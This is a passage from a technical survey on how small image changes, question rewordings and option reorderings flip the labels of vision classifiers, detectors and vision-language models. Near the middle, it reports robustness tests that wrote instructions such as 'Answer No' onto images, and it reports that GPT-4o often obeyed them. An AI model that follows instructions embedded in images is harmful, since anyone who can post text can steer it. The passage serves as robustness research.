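Entropy also separates cases that the other measures treat as equal. If an image's four flips go to four different labels instead of one, its entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.30, while its flip rate stays at 50%. But entropy does not depend on which label the original image received. If the original is labeled "bicycle" and all eight copies are labeled "vehicle", the entropy is 0.35, the same as for an image with a single flip, although the flip rate is 100%.

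### The number of perturbations and the margin of error

An affected share means little without the number of perturbed copies per image, because each extra copy is another chance to find a flip. With one copy per image, the affected share equals the flip rate. If each copy had an independent 6% chance of flipping, the affected share would be 39% with eight copies and 81% with 27.

Real flips tend to cluster in the same images, so the affected share grows more slowly than it would if flips were independent. With eight sideways shifts per image, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured a flip rate of 6% and an affected share of 17% for one vision-language model. Neither figure can be reliably converted into the other, and two models can be compared fairly only if both were tested with the same perturbations.

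Clustering also widens the confidence interval, the range of flip rates consistent with the data. In the earlier example of 100 photographs with ten shifts each, 60 flips came from 17 photographs. A standard formula that treats the 1,000 copies as independent gives 6% plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. This interval is too narrow because ten copies of one photograph are not ten separate pieces of evidence. If the 17 photographs had three or four flips each, a calculation that treats the photograph as the unit gives plus or minus 2.6 points.

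Testers usually get such an interval by resampling whole photographs. The tester draws 100 photographs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten copies of each one drawn. The tester then calculates the flip rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. A photograph with several objects should still be drawn as a whole, since its objects share the same light and camera. Another rough check is to repeat the test on separate images. Wani and colleagues averaged four runs, each on a different set of 3,500 images.

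### Choosing the perturbations

| Perturbation | What it imitates | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | A slight turn of the camera | Part of the object leaves the picture |
| Crop | Tighter framing | The crop removes a rider, so "cyclist" is no longer right |
| Scaling | An object slightly nearer or farther away | Resizing also blurs fine detail |
| Rotation | A tilted camera | Empty corners appear, and arrows point elsewhere |
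| Brightness | A passing cloud or a change of exposure | A dark object disappears into the shadows |
| Compression | Storage or transmission of the image | Small objects lose the details that identify them |

Neighbouring video frames supply natural perturbations too, though there the tester cannot be sure that the object has stayed the same.

Shifts come in two main kinds. A wrap-around shift moves the pixels that leave one edge to the opposite edge. It loses no information, but it creates a seam that no camera would produce. A real re-crop moves a window within a larger image, which imitates a turning camera. Shifman and Weiss resized images to 256 × 256 pixels, moved a 224 × 224 window within them, and used only images whose object stayed inside every window.

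The kind of shift used in a test can change whether a network appears stable. Shifman and Weiss tested a network designed to be immune to wrap-around shifts, but when they re-cropped images by up to nine pixels, 12% of images got a different label for at least one position. Anyone judging a claim of perfect stability should therefore check which kind of shift was tested. The kind of shift can also change how networks rank. Michaeli and Soudry found that a standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the networks they compared under re-cropping, but did better than three more elaborate designs when the shifts were fractions of a pixel.

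Sometimes a perturbation changes the right answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30 degrees. This should not affect whether a picture contains an elephant, but it could affect the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Mirroring can change an object's correct label, as when a left-turn sign becomes a right-turn sign. A simple safeguard is to have people label a sample of the most heavily altered copies without seeing the originals. If their labels differ from the original label, the perturbation is too strong or unsuitable for that object.

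The tester must also decide whether to report the average or the worst case. The flip rate is an average over perturbations, while the affected share reflects the worst perturbation tested for each image. The average is suitable for a system that photographs each object once. The worst case matters more for a car's camera, which captures each object in many positions.

Worst-case accuracy, a related measure, is the share of images that the model labels correctly at every position. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests, the XCiT-Small network labelled 82.0% of images correctly when they were unshifted, but only 70.9% correctly at all 169 positions within six pixels of the original. Worst-case accuracy leaves out flips between two wrong labels, so it does not replace the affected share.

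### Why shifts flip labels

The instability that comes from keeping only every second response is an example of aliasing, in which samples too far apart to capture a fine pattern produce a false one instead. Aliasing can also make wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Avoiding it requires at least two samples for every cycle of the finest pattern.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example using max pooling, a common step that divides responses into pairs and keeps the larger of each. Max pooling reduces the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one position, every pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the next layer receives 1, 1, 1, 1 instead.

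Zhang's remedy is anti-aliasing, which blurs the responses before discarding any. The layer first takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. It then replaces each value with a weighted average, giving the value itself a weight of one half and each neighbour a weight of one quarter, and keeps every second result. The original row now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75 four times. The two outputs still differ, but by much less.

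Blurring cannot remove the problem completely, because later steps in the network can create new fine patterns. Azulay and Weiss take a row containing a single 1 and a copy of it shifted by one position. After blurring and discarding every second value, the rows are 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, which both add up to 8. If the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6, so the total depends on the shift again.

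Michaeli and Soudry dealt with this by filtering around those later steps too. Under random wrap-around shifts, the flip rate of XCiT-Small fell from 8.6% to 0.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy, but training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same eight processors. They also tried a method that needs less computing, which chooses the responses to keep according to the image's content. It eliminated flips for whole-pixel shifts but left a flip rate of 6% for half-pixel shifts, which a test restricted to whole pixels would have missed.

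Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted images helped mainly with images altered in the same way as the training images. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes this training as improving stability without removing the cause of the instability.

Shifman and Weiss offer a method that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. When the camera turns slightly, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. For DINOv2, a large vision model from Meta, the method reduced the share of images affected by one-pixel shifts from 6.6% to 1.2%, but it also reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%.

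### Results on image classifiers

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 images with four one-pixel changes. They moved the crop window, moved a shrunken picture across a black background, repeated that move with the background filled in from the picture's own colours, and enlarged the shrunken picture by one pixel. Shrinking the picture caused much of the instability in the last three tests. When the picture was close to its usual size, a one-pixel change flipped the label about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels across in the more modern networks.

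Moving the crop window flipped 6% of labels in one version of ResNet50 and 14% in another that was trained separately. A team therefore cannot assume its own model has the flip rate published for the same architecture.

The first large benchmark for flips was ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from a standard collection of photographs. They turned each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten perturbations such as noise, blur, brightness and rotation. In most sequences each frame alters the one before it, so the picture might slide sideways one pixel at a time. Their flip probability is the share of steps at which the label changes:

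flip probability = (1/m(n − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ŷ(xᵢⱼ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

Here m is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, and j runs from 2 to n. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, they compared each frame with the clean image instead.

Comparing each frame with the one before it can give a very different figure from comparing it with the original. Suppose a sequence has 31 frames, the first of which is the original, and the label changes for good at frame 11. Only one of the 30 steps is a flip, or 3%, but 21 of the 30 altered frames differ from the original, or 70%. If the label alternates at every frame, the figures are 100% and 50%. Comparing neighbouring frames suits a system in which every label switch causes a problem, while comparing with the original measures how far the label depends on the perturbation.

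ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, changed its label at 15.6% of steps when the picture gradually changed size. For this benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich define "flip rate" as a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet50's average flip rate of 58% therefore means that its label changed a little over half as often as AlexNet's, at about 8% of steps.

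Zhang ran ResNet50 on the same benchmark with and without anti-aliasing.

| Perturbation | Flip probability, standard | Flip probability, anti-aliased |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Scaling | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| Rotation | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Brightness | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Average of all ten | 7.9% | 6.9% |

Scaling and brightness changes have no common unit of size, so the rows do not show that scaling is more dangerous in general. In a separate test, Zhang gave ResNet50 two randomly shifted copies of the same image. The two labels differed 10.8% of the time for the standard network and 8.7% for the anti-aliased one. The anti-aliased network was also slightly more accurate, at 77.0% against 76.2%. Anti-aliasing was clearly worthwhile, but most of the instability remained.

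Larger models and larger training sets have not removed this instability either. The next table shows Shifman and Weiss's results for re-cropped images. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and ConvNeXt-L is a large modern convolutional network.

| Network | Flip rate, up to 1 pixel | Affected share, up to 1 pixel | Flip rate, up to 9 pixels | Affected share, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
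| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| Network immune to wrap-around shifts | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

OpenCLIP was no more stable than the much older ResNet50, despite its very large training set. As the range of shifts grows, the affected share rises far more steeply than the flip rate, partly because there are more positions to try. If diagonal shifts count, there are eight possible shifts within one pixel and 360 within nine.

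The network's internal description of an image can also change when the label doesn't. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2's descriptions to find the most similar picture to each image in a collection of 1,300. Some one-pixel shift changed the most similar picture for about 38% of images, and the label for 6.6%. A system that uses these descriptions directly, for instance to recognise an object it has seen before, may be less stable than the label test suggests.

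Engineers often shrink a model to make it faster, so the test should use the version that will be deployed. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) speeds up vision transformers by keeping fewer of the tokens that represent image patches. Rotation flipped 4.7% of labels in the full version of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. It flipped 4.6% with 90% of tokens kept, 9.4% with half, and 45.3% with a quarter. Mild compression did not raise the flip rate here, but the full model's rate would have been far too low for the most compressed version.

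### Results on object detectors

Published tests of detectors mostly report accuracy rather than how often labels flip. For example, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tracks how the accuracy of three recent detectors (YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR) falls as image quality drops.

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, came closer to measuring instability. They placed each image at four positions on a black background, no more than a pixel apart in each direction. They then searched for the combinations of positions that gave the highest and lowest average precision on the whole collection. Average precision summarizes how many objects a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises, and they counted an overlap of at least 0.5 as a match. With 5,000 images there were too many combinations to try, so they adjusted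 one image at a time.

The gap between the best and worst results was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. These gaps are about as large as the differences between the detectors, so a one-pixel shift could change which detector looks best. Anti-aliasing reduced the gap for Faster R-CNN to 4.6 points.

In one example, RetinaNet labelled the same animal an elephant in one copy of the image and a cow in the other. But the gap in average precision does not measure how common such flips were, because lost objects, misplaced boxes and new false alarms also contribute to it.

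More recent evidence suggests that lost objects are a bigger problem than wrong labels. *ContextShift* (2026) tested five detectors with rotation, resizing and shifting. When performance fell, it was mainly because detections disappeared, and wrong labels seldom replaced them. Even shifting, the mildest change, reduced detections per image by 9.3% on average.

A small drop in confidence can remove an object from a detector's output even if its box stays the same. In an example from *LexiDet-OVD*, a detector drew the same box around a person for the prompts "human" and "person", but its confidence was 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person", so only "person" passed the threshold of 0.10. That test varied the words instead of the image, but shifting the image slightly would have the same effect if it lowered the confidence to just below the threshold. Saving detections below the threshold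 lets a tester distinguish objects the detector nearly reported from those it did not find at all.

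## Testing multimodal models with changed images and questions

A vision-language model receives a question as well as an image, so its label for the bicycle at the kerb can change even when the image doesn't. For example, the label may change because the tester listed "vehicle" before "bicycle" or asked "Can you tell me what this is?" instead of "What is this?" A change from "bicycle" to "bike" is not a label flip, so the tester has to decide how to turn text answers into labels, and then test changes to the question as well as the image.

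### Turning an answer into a label

The most repeatable method is to score a fixed list of options by the probability the model assigns to each, as Wani and colleagues did, because every run then yields one label from the list. But a deployed system may use the model's written answer instead, and the two can differ. In their tests, Qwen3-VL-32B got 44.1% of questions right, compared with 65.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version. They link the larger model's lower score to the scoring method and draw no conclusions from that model. Some commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

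The alternative is to let the model answer freely. *C³PO* (2026), a test of multimodal models, does this because a model answering multiple-choice questions can guess, eliminate options or favor certain positions. But free answers are not always more accurate. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models name the objects in 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They compared free answers with answers to a prompt that listed all 1,000 names. In the table, "nearest name" means that software replaced the model's answer with the category closest to it in meaning.

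| Model | Free answer, nearest name | Full list, exact match | Full list, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% |

The last two columns differ because models sometimes gave a name that was not on the list. Counting those answers as wrong lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score by ten points. Replacing them with the nearest listed name only partly solves the problem, since for Qwen3-VL it produced a correct category just 39% of the time. In a flip test, it can also create false flips if two descriptions of the same object are matched to different names. The tester should therefore save the original text and report how many answers were not on the list.

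With a short list, the result depends on which wrong options it includes. If the alternatives to "bicycle" are "teapot", "violin" and "cloud", the answer will rarely change. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 10% to 15% when they replaced random wrong options with categories that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one. For a self-driving car, the options should include every label that the planner treats differently.

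When models answer in free text, the tester must merge synonyms before counting flips. *Exploring and Evaluating Multimodal Knowledge Reasoning Consistency of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a table of alternative names taken from Wikipedia. A second language model can judge pairs of names that such a table does not cover. The judge in *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) classifies a pair of object names as synonyms, as a broader and a narrower term, or as neither. The tester can then merge the synonyms, list the broader and narrower pairs separately, and count the rest as flips.

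Judging answers in pairs can cause errors when a word is ambiguous. A judge may accept "bike" as a synonym for both "bicycle" and "motorcycle", although a bicycle is not a motorcycle. Assigning each distinct answer to one label and reusing that decision throughout the test is safer. People should also check a sample of the decisions. In *CLASH* (2025), a test of whether models notice contradictions between images and text, simple text matching and two model judges typically gave scores within 1 to 3 percentage points of each other. That is close enough for measuring accuracy, but errors of that size would matter a great deal for a flip rate of 6%.

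Random word choice can also produce flips. If a model answers "bicycle" 90% of the time and "vehicle" 10% of the time for the same photograph and question, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and its default differs between services. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a test that ran Gemini 2.0 Flash at its default temperature of 1.0 and Llama-4-Scout with no randomness, taking one answer per image from each. That setup is reasonable for measuring accuracy over thousands of images, but a flip test with the same settings would make Gemini look less stable than it is.

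Rosenfeld and colleagues normally switched the randomness off. If it is on in the deployed system, the tester can repeat each question instead. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which language models answered each question five times for each of four orderings of the options. The variation among the five answers shows how much variation is due to chance, and the tester can subtract it from the variation between orderings.

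### Changing the question

The order of the answer options can matter more than a small change to the image. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on 191 questions about images, with the options in every possible order. A question with four options had 24 orders.

| How the model answers | Average accuracy | Same answer in every order |
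|---|---|---|
| Picks the letter of an option | 40.3% | 17.3% |
| Options have letters, but the tester scores their wording | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Options have no letters, and the tester scores their wording | 46.6% | 61.3% |

When the model picked letters, 83% of the questions had at least one flip. Removing the letters cut that share by more than half but raised average accuracy by only six points. Letters were not the only cause of flips. In one example, the model's answer changed to "Bugs Bunny" when the three wrong options were reordered, even though the right answer, "Mickey Mouse", stayed in second place. This happened both with and without letters.

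A language model's answer can change with the order of the options because each word-piece in the prompt has a position number and can use information only from the word-pieces before it. Moving an option changes both its position and the information available to it. Cheng and colleagues gave all the options the same starting position and blocked information from passing between them. On 75 questions with four options, the share that got the same answer in every order rose from 49% to 93%. Rounding caused the remaining changes. Running the altered model at higher numerical precision eliminated them, but higher precision did not help the original model. Accuracy stayed at about 39% throughout, so most of the answers the altered model repeated were wrong.

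A tester who shuffles the answer options for every altered image will count order effects as image effects. The order should stay fixed while the image changes, and a separate test should vary the order. Testing four rotations is usually practical when testing all 24 orders is not. Rotation changes "A, B, C, D" to "B, C, D, A", and so on until each option has been in every position. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) used such rotations on text-only questions and found that changes that made language models less sensitive to order did not consistently make them more accurate.

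Rewording has a smaller effect in most published tests. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a test with eight wordings of a question about an object's colour. Across three models, the answer to a reworded question matched the answer to the original 93.9% of the time on average, and all eight answers agreed for 81.7% of samples. A larger model, InternVL-26B, was less stable, with an average match of 80%. Its answers reflected the image much less often after "Can you tell me the color of" or "Describe the color of" than after most other wordings.

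Rosenfeld and colleagues tried 10 rewordings and 11 languages, asking for an answer in English each time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer under at least one rewording for 33% of questions, and under at least one translation for 39%. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the rewordings and translations, so some answers may have changed because the meaning of the question did. A team that tests its system in several languages should have a fluent speaker check the questions.

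The wording of a question also affects how often a model's answer flips when the image changes. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) added polite filler to questions, such as a request to read carefully, and altered each image in 78 ways. They compared short and long wordings for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, two image collections and four kinds of question. The longer wording lowered the flip rate in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the average relative reduction was 24%.

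Bucarelli and colleagues suggest that longer wording spreads the model's attention across both coarse and fine detail, so a change to either does less damage. Their evidence is moderate, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 between their measure and the movement in the model's scores. Whatever the explanation, filler raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on unaltered photographs of everyday scenes from 73.4% to 84.3%, so two models tested with different wordings are hard to compare.

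Changing the format of a question can also change a model's answer. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, took open-ended questions that models had answered correctly and rephrased them as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, three open models (Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V) got at least one of the new versions wrong more than 15% of the time. The models also directed less of their attention to the relevant part of the image. In one comparison, the share fell from 19% for open-ended questions to about 12% for yes/no questions.

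These results do not establish that open questions are more reliable. Fan and colleagues started only with questions that the models had answered correctly in open form, so they could find failures in the other two formats but not in the open one. A fair comparison would also start with questions answered correctly in yes/no form and count how many the models got wrong in open form. Still, a flip rate measured in one format may not apply to a system that uses another.

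### How often small image changes alter the answer

Rosenfeld and colleagues altered each image in 27 ways. They shifted it sideways by up to 16 pixels (eight versions), added or cropped a border (eight), rotated it by 30 degrees in either direction (two), shrank it (three) and wrote a short text on it (six). Most of their results come from NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions, each paired with two photographs that have different right answers. They tested the two commercial models on only 560 images from this set.

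| Model | Flip rate, all changes | Affected share, all changes | Affected share, shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% | 14% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6% | 32% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 14% | 93% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% | 17% |

The open models gave a different answer for 4% to 9% of altered images, and typically about a third of images had at least one flip. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that share was similar on three other sets of questions, at 34% to 38%. Some flips involved large swings in probability, as in the butterfly example.

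GPT-4o's 93% is misleading as a measure of visual stability because some of the texts written on the images were instructions, such as "Answer 'No'" and "You must answer 'I don't know'". A model that follows the second instruction will change its answer to every question. The texts alone changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers for 92% of images, compared with 19% for shifts. Following text in an image is a serious weakness in a robot or car, since anyone can put up a sign, but testers should report it separately from visual instability.

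LLaVA's low figures may overstate its stability, because the model shrinks every image to 336 pixels across before processing it. This shrinks the shifts too, making the test milder.

### Flips cluster on fragile images

In the shift tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flips were concentrated in certain images. At least one of the eight shifts caused a flip in 17% of images, compared with the 39% (1 − 0.94⁸) expected if each shift had caused a flip in 6% of images, independently of the others.

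A flip rate of 6% over eight shifts averages 0.48 flips per image. The 17% of images with any flips therefore averaged about 2.8 each (0.48 / 0.17). If flips were independent, about 39% of images would have had at least one, and those images would have averaged about 1.2 each (0.48 / 0.39). So a minority of images are fragile and change answers under roughly a third of the shifts, while the other images keep the same answer under all eight.

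Other tests show the same clustering. For Qwen3-VL-2B, Wani and colleagues found a flip rate of 6.2% and an affected share of 16.8% over eight shifts, compared with the 40% expected if flips were independent. Rewording questions also produced clustered changes. In the colour test, answers to the seven reworded questions differed from the original answer 6.1% of the time, but these changes affected only 18% of samples, compared with about 36% expected if they were independent.

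Clustering helps a tester who can do only a few runs. If three of the eight shifts flip an image's answer, testing four shifts at random will catch at least one flip 93% of the time. If only one shift flips the answer, the chance is 50%. Clustering also means that the average flip rate describes few real objects. A car's model with an average flip rate of 6% will label many bicycles consistently but change its label repeatedly for a few.

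### Stable answers are more often right

A fragile answer is also more likely to be wrong. The next table shows Rosenfeld and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly. The last column is calculated from the other figures, so its values are approximate.

| Answer stayed the same under | Share of questions | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
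|---|---|---|---|
| All rewordings | 67% | 85% | 66% |
| All image changes | 71% | 88% | 56% |
| All translations | 61% | 87% | 66% |
| All of the above | 43% | 91% | 69% |

The image changes separate right from wrong answers best. When at least one image change altered the answer, the model was right 56% of the time, on questions where guessing would give about 50%. This table shows 71% of questions as stable, but the 36% reported as affected for the same model would leave 64% stable, so the two analyses may have used different sets of changes.

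Requiring answers to be stable under every change raises accuracy a little further, but fewer than half of the questions pass. Even so, 9% of the stable answers were wrong. These errors affect about 4% of all questions, and further testing with the same changes would not expose them.

Fragility depends partly on the image and the question, so one model's flips help somewhat to predict another's. The correlation between models was weak to moderate, at 0.35 for the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and 0.11 to 0.17 between LLaVA and the others, where 1 means two models are unstable on exactly the same questions.

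Rosenfeld and colleagues used this overlap to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. They recorded which kinds of change altered the open models' answers, and trained a simple classifier on three-quarters of the questions. On the remaining quarter, the classifier could identify 40% of Gemini's correct answers at 92% precision, meaning that 92% of the answers it picked were correct. Using Gemini's own confidence instead, they could identify only 21% at the same precision.

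Suppose Gemini, with its accuracy of 82%, answers 820 of 1,000 questions correctly. The classifier would accept about 357 answers, 328 right and 29 wrong. The error rate would fall from 18% overall to 8% among accepted answers, but the method gives no reason to trust the other 643. It also requires running several models on many altered copies, which is practical for checking stored images but probably too slow for a moving car. Since the classifier was trained and tested on questions from the same set, a team would need to test it again on its own images.

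### Larger models and hidden changes

Wani and colleagues repeated much of this work with newer models and added a look inside them. Their main tests used SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about the objects, numbers and positions in a scene. The results for Qwen3-VL-2B were:

| Change to the image | Flip rate | Affected share |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Added or cropped border | 6.5% | 16.9% |
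| Shrinking | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Shrinking, with a border | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Written instruction to choose another answer | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Random text | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Empty text box | 4.3% | 4.4% |

The two measures rank the changes differently because shifts had eight versions and shrinking had one. The last three rows separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of covering part of the picture. Text containing an instruction flipped 19.2% of answers, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box, so most of its effect came from its content.

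Across all the changes, 2,821 right answers became wrong and 2,690 wrong answers became right. Rotating an image can change the correct answer to a question about position, so Wani and colleagues also tested 100 GQA images with changes that leave every object in place. Blurring flipped 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression flipped 7.4%, while changes to brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%. Answers therefore flip even when the layout stays the same, but 100 images are too few to give precise rates.

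They then measured how far each change moved the model's internal numbers, relative to the typical difference between two unrelated images. Adding a written instruction to the image moved the internal description of the answer by 78% of that difference on average. About four-fifths of the answers stayed the same, so much of this movement probably happened in cases where a flip test would record no change.

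For ordinary image changes, the hidden movement was much smaller, at 4% of the yardstick for shifts and 9% for rotations. These figures also include differences in how the model phrased its answer. The finding is therefore strong for text written on an image but much weaker for a slight rotation. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, in each layer of the network, changes that flipped an answer moved the internal numbers further than changes that did not.

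Larger models were more accurate but no more stable, as the SEEDBench results below show. The affected share covers all changes, including written instructions.

| Model | Accuracy | Affected share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
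| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

The written instructions do not account for all of this, because under shifts alone the affected share rose from 22.9% for the smaller Gemma model to 35.5% for the larger one. However, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the most stable model in the table, is also the least accurate. Its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model that always chose the first option would be perfectly stable.

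Rosenfeld and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an earlier Qwen family, where the larger model had an affected share of 36% and the smaller one 52%. They used different questions and took the models' written answers instead of scoring options. Model size therefore does not reliably predict the affected share, and a team that switches to a larger version of its model has to repeat the test.

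### What the results say about naming objects

Most questions in both studies were about something other than an object's identity. Rosenfeld and colleagues break down their SEEDBench results by question type, apparently for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sideways shifts affected 16% of images for questions about an object's identity, compared with 26% for its location and 31% for counting. The 21% average across all types therefore overstates how unstable object labels are, but one image in six is still a lot for shifts of at most 16 pixels.

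Wani and colleagues also used POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the picture. Given a blank image, the model almost always answered "no". When rotating or shrinking a real image changed the answer, it was mostly from a correct "yes" to "no", as if the model were returning to that default. The same changes also corrected some wrong "yes" answers. For several of the changes, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL flipped at least as often as the 2-billion-parameter version. However, a wrong "no" to "Is there a bicycle?" corresponds to a detector losing the bicycle, and doesn't show whether the model would call it a vehicle instead.

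Qwen3-VL, from 2025, is the newest model in either study. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a broader test of damaged and altered images, also found that vision-language models were highly sensitive to resizing and changes of position. The brightness tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used physics questions, so it is still unclear whether the latest commercial models name objects more consistently.

### The same object from another side

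Walking around a parked bicycle changes its appearance far more than shifting an image of it by two pixels, but it is still a bicycle. A direct test would be to photograph each object from several angles, ask the model to name it in each photograph separately, and count how often the name changes. Published tests with several viewpoints mostly measure something other than these changes in naming.

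The closest evidence comes from tests of vision encoders alone. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports how well encoders label the parts of an image that belong to an object, given example views from other angles. Performance generally fell as the new angle got further from those in the examples. Encoders did poorly on an object with a very thin structure, probably because its appearance changes so much with the angle, and a bicycle has the same problem.

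*MultiView-Bench* (2026), which includes newer commercial models, tests whether a model can combine several views into one account of a scene. On one task with three views, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.0% when the views were not rotated and 64.0% when they were rotated by 23 degrees. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 74.7% to 58.3%. A larger rotation is not always harder, since one Gemini model scored 60.7% at 45 degrees but 78.0% at 90 degrees. A model could name every object correctly and still fail this task, because it also requires working out how the views fit together.

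With several cameras, a tester must also decide which detections show the same object. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) includes a test of this for robots. The model is shown an object marked in one camera's image and must choose the box that contains it in another camera's image, with similar objects among the wrong choices. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that both open and commercial models struggle to match objects between views and to notice inconsistencies. A tester should therefore match the objects by hand or from the known camera positions, rather than rely on the model under test.

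The results should show the flip rate at each angle, measured against a clear side view. A model that names bicycles correctly from seven of eight directions but calls them "other" from directly behind will have a modest average flip rate, even though a car catching up with a cyclist is usually directly behind.

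## Measuring label changes in video

A flip between two video frames is harder to interpret than a flip after a two-pixel shift, because the bicycle, the camera and the light may all change between frames. Before counting flips, the tester has to establish which detections show the same object.

### Matching detections of one object

| Method | How it links detections | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
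| Annotated identities | People number each object and mark it in every frame | Expensive |
| Tracking that ignores labels | Software compares position, movement or appearance | May confuse neighbouring objects |
| Position in a 3D map | Software works out which point in the world each pixel shows | Works only for things that stay still |

Annotated identities are the most reliable way to link detections of the same object across frames. Software pairs each annotated box with the detection that fits it best in that frame, then uses the object's annotated ID number to connect the frames. Wang and colleagues linked detections this way to measure how steady the detected boxes were. But many video collections lack the necessary annotations. Shankar and colleagues could test detectors on only one of their two collections, because the other had boxes for just one frame per second.

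Without annotations, the tester needs a tracker. A typical tracker predicts where each object will appear in the next frame and pairs the predictions with the new detections. For a flip test, the tracker must ignore labels during this pairing, but many trackers use them. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (Li, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on TAO, a video collection with more than 800 categories. The association score, which measures how well a tracker keeps the detections of one object together, was 33.5 out of 100 when the tracker ignored labels and 27.4 when it paired only detections with the same label.

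Even 33.5 is a low score, so a tester cannot assume a tracker's links are correct. If a tracker swaps a bicycle with the motorcycle beside it, a correct change of label will look like a flip. People should check a sample of the tracks, especially those with many flips.

Two other steps can distort the count. Detectors often draw several boxes around one object and then delete the duplicates, but many compare only boxes with the same label, so one object can have both a "bicycle" box and a "vehicle" box in the same frame. The tester should delete duplicates regardless of label and keep the box with the highest score, unless the real system passes both boxes on. Some trackers smooth labels over a track, so the tester should save the detector's labels before that step.

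### How a tracker can hide a flip

A tracker that matches objects only within a category treats an object whose label changes as a new object. *CORT* (Cittadini, De Siena and Buttazzo, 2024) describes such a tracker, designed for speed. With two cars, two buses and two motorbikes, it compares 12 pairs of old and new positions instead of 36.

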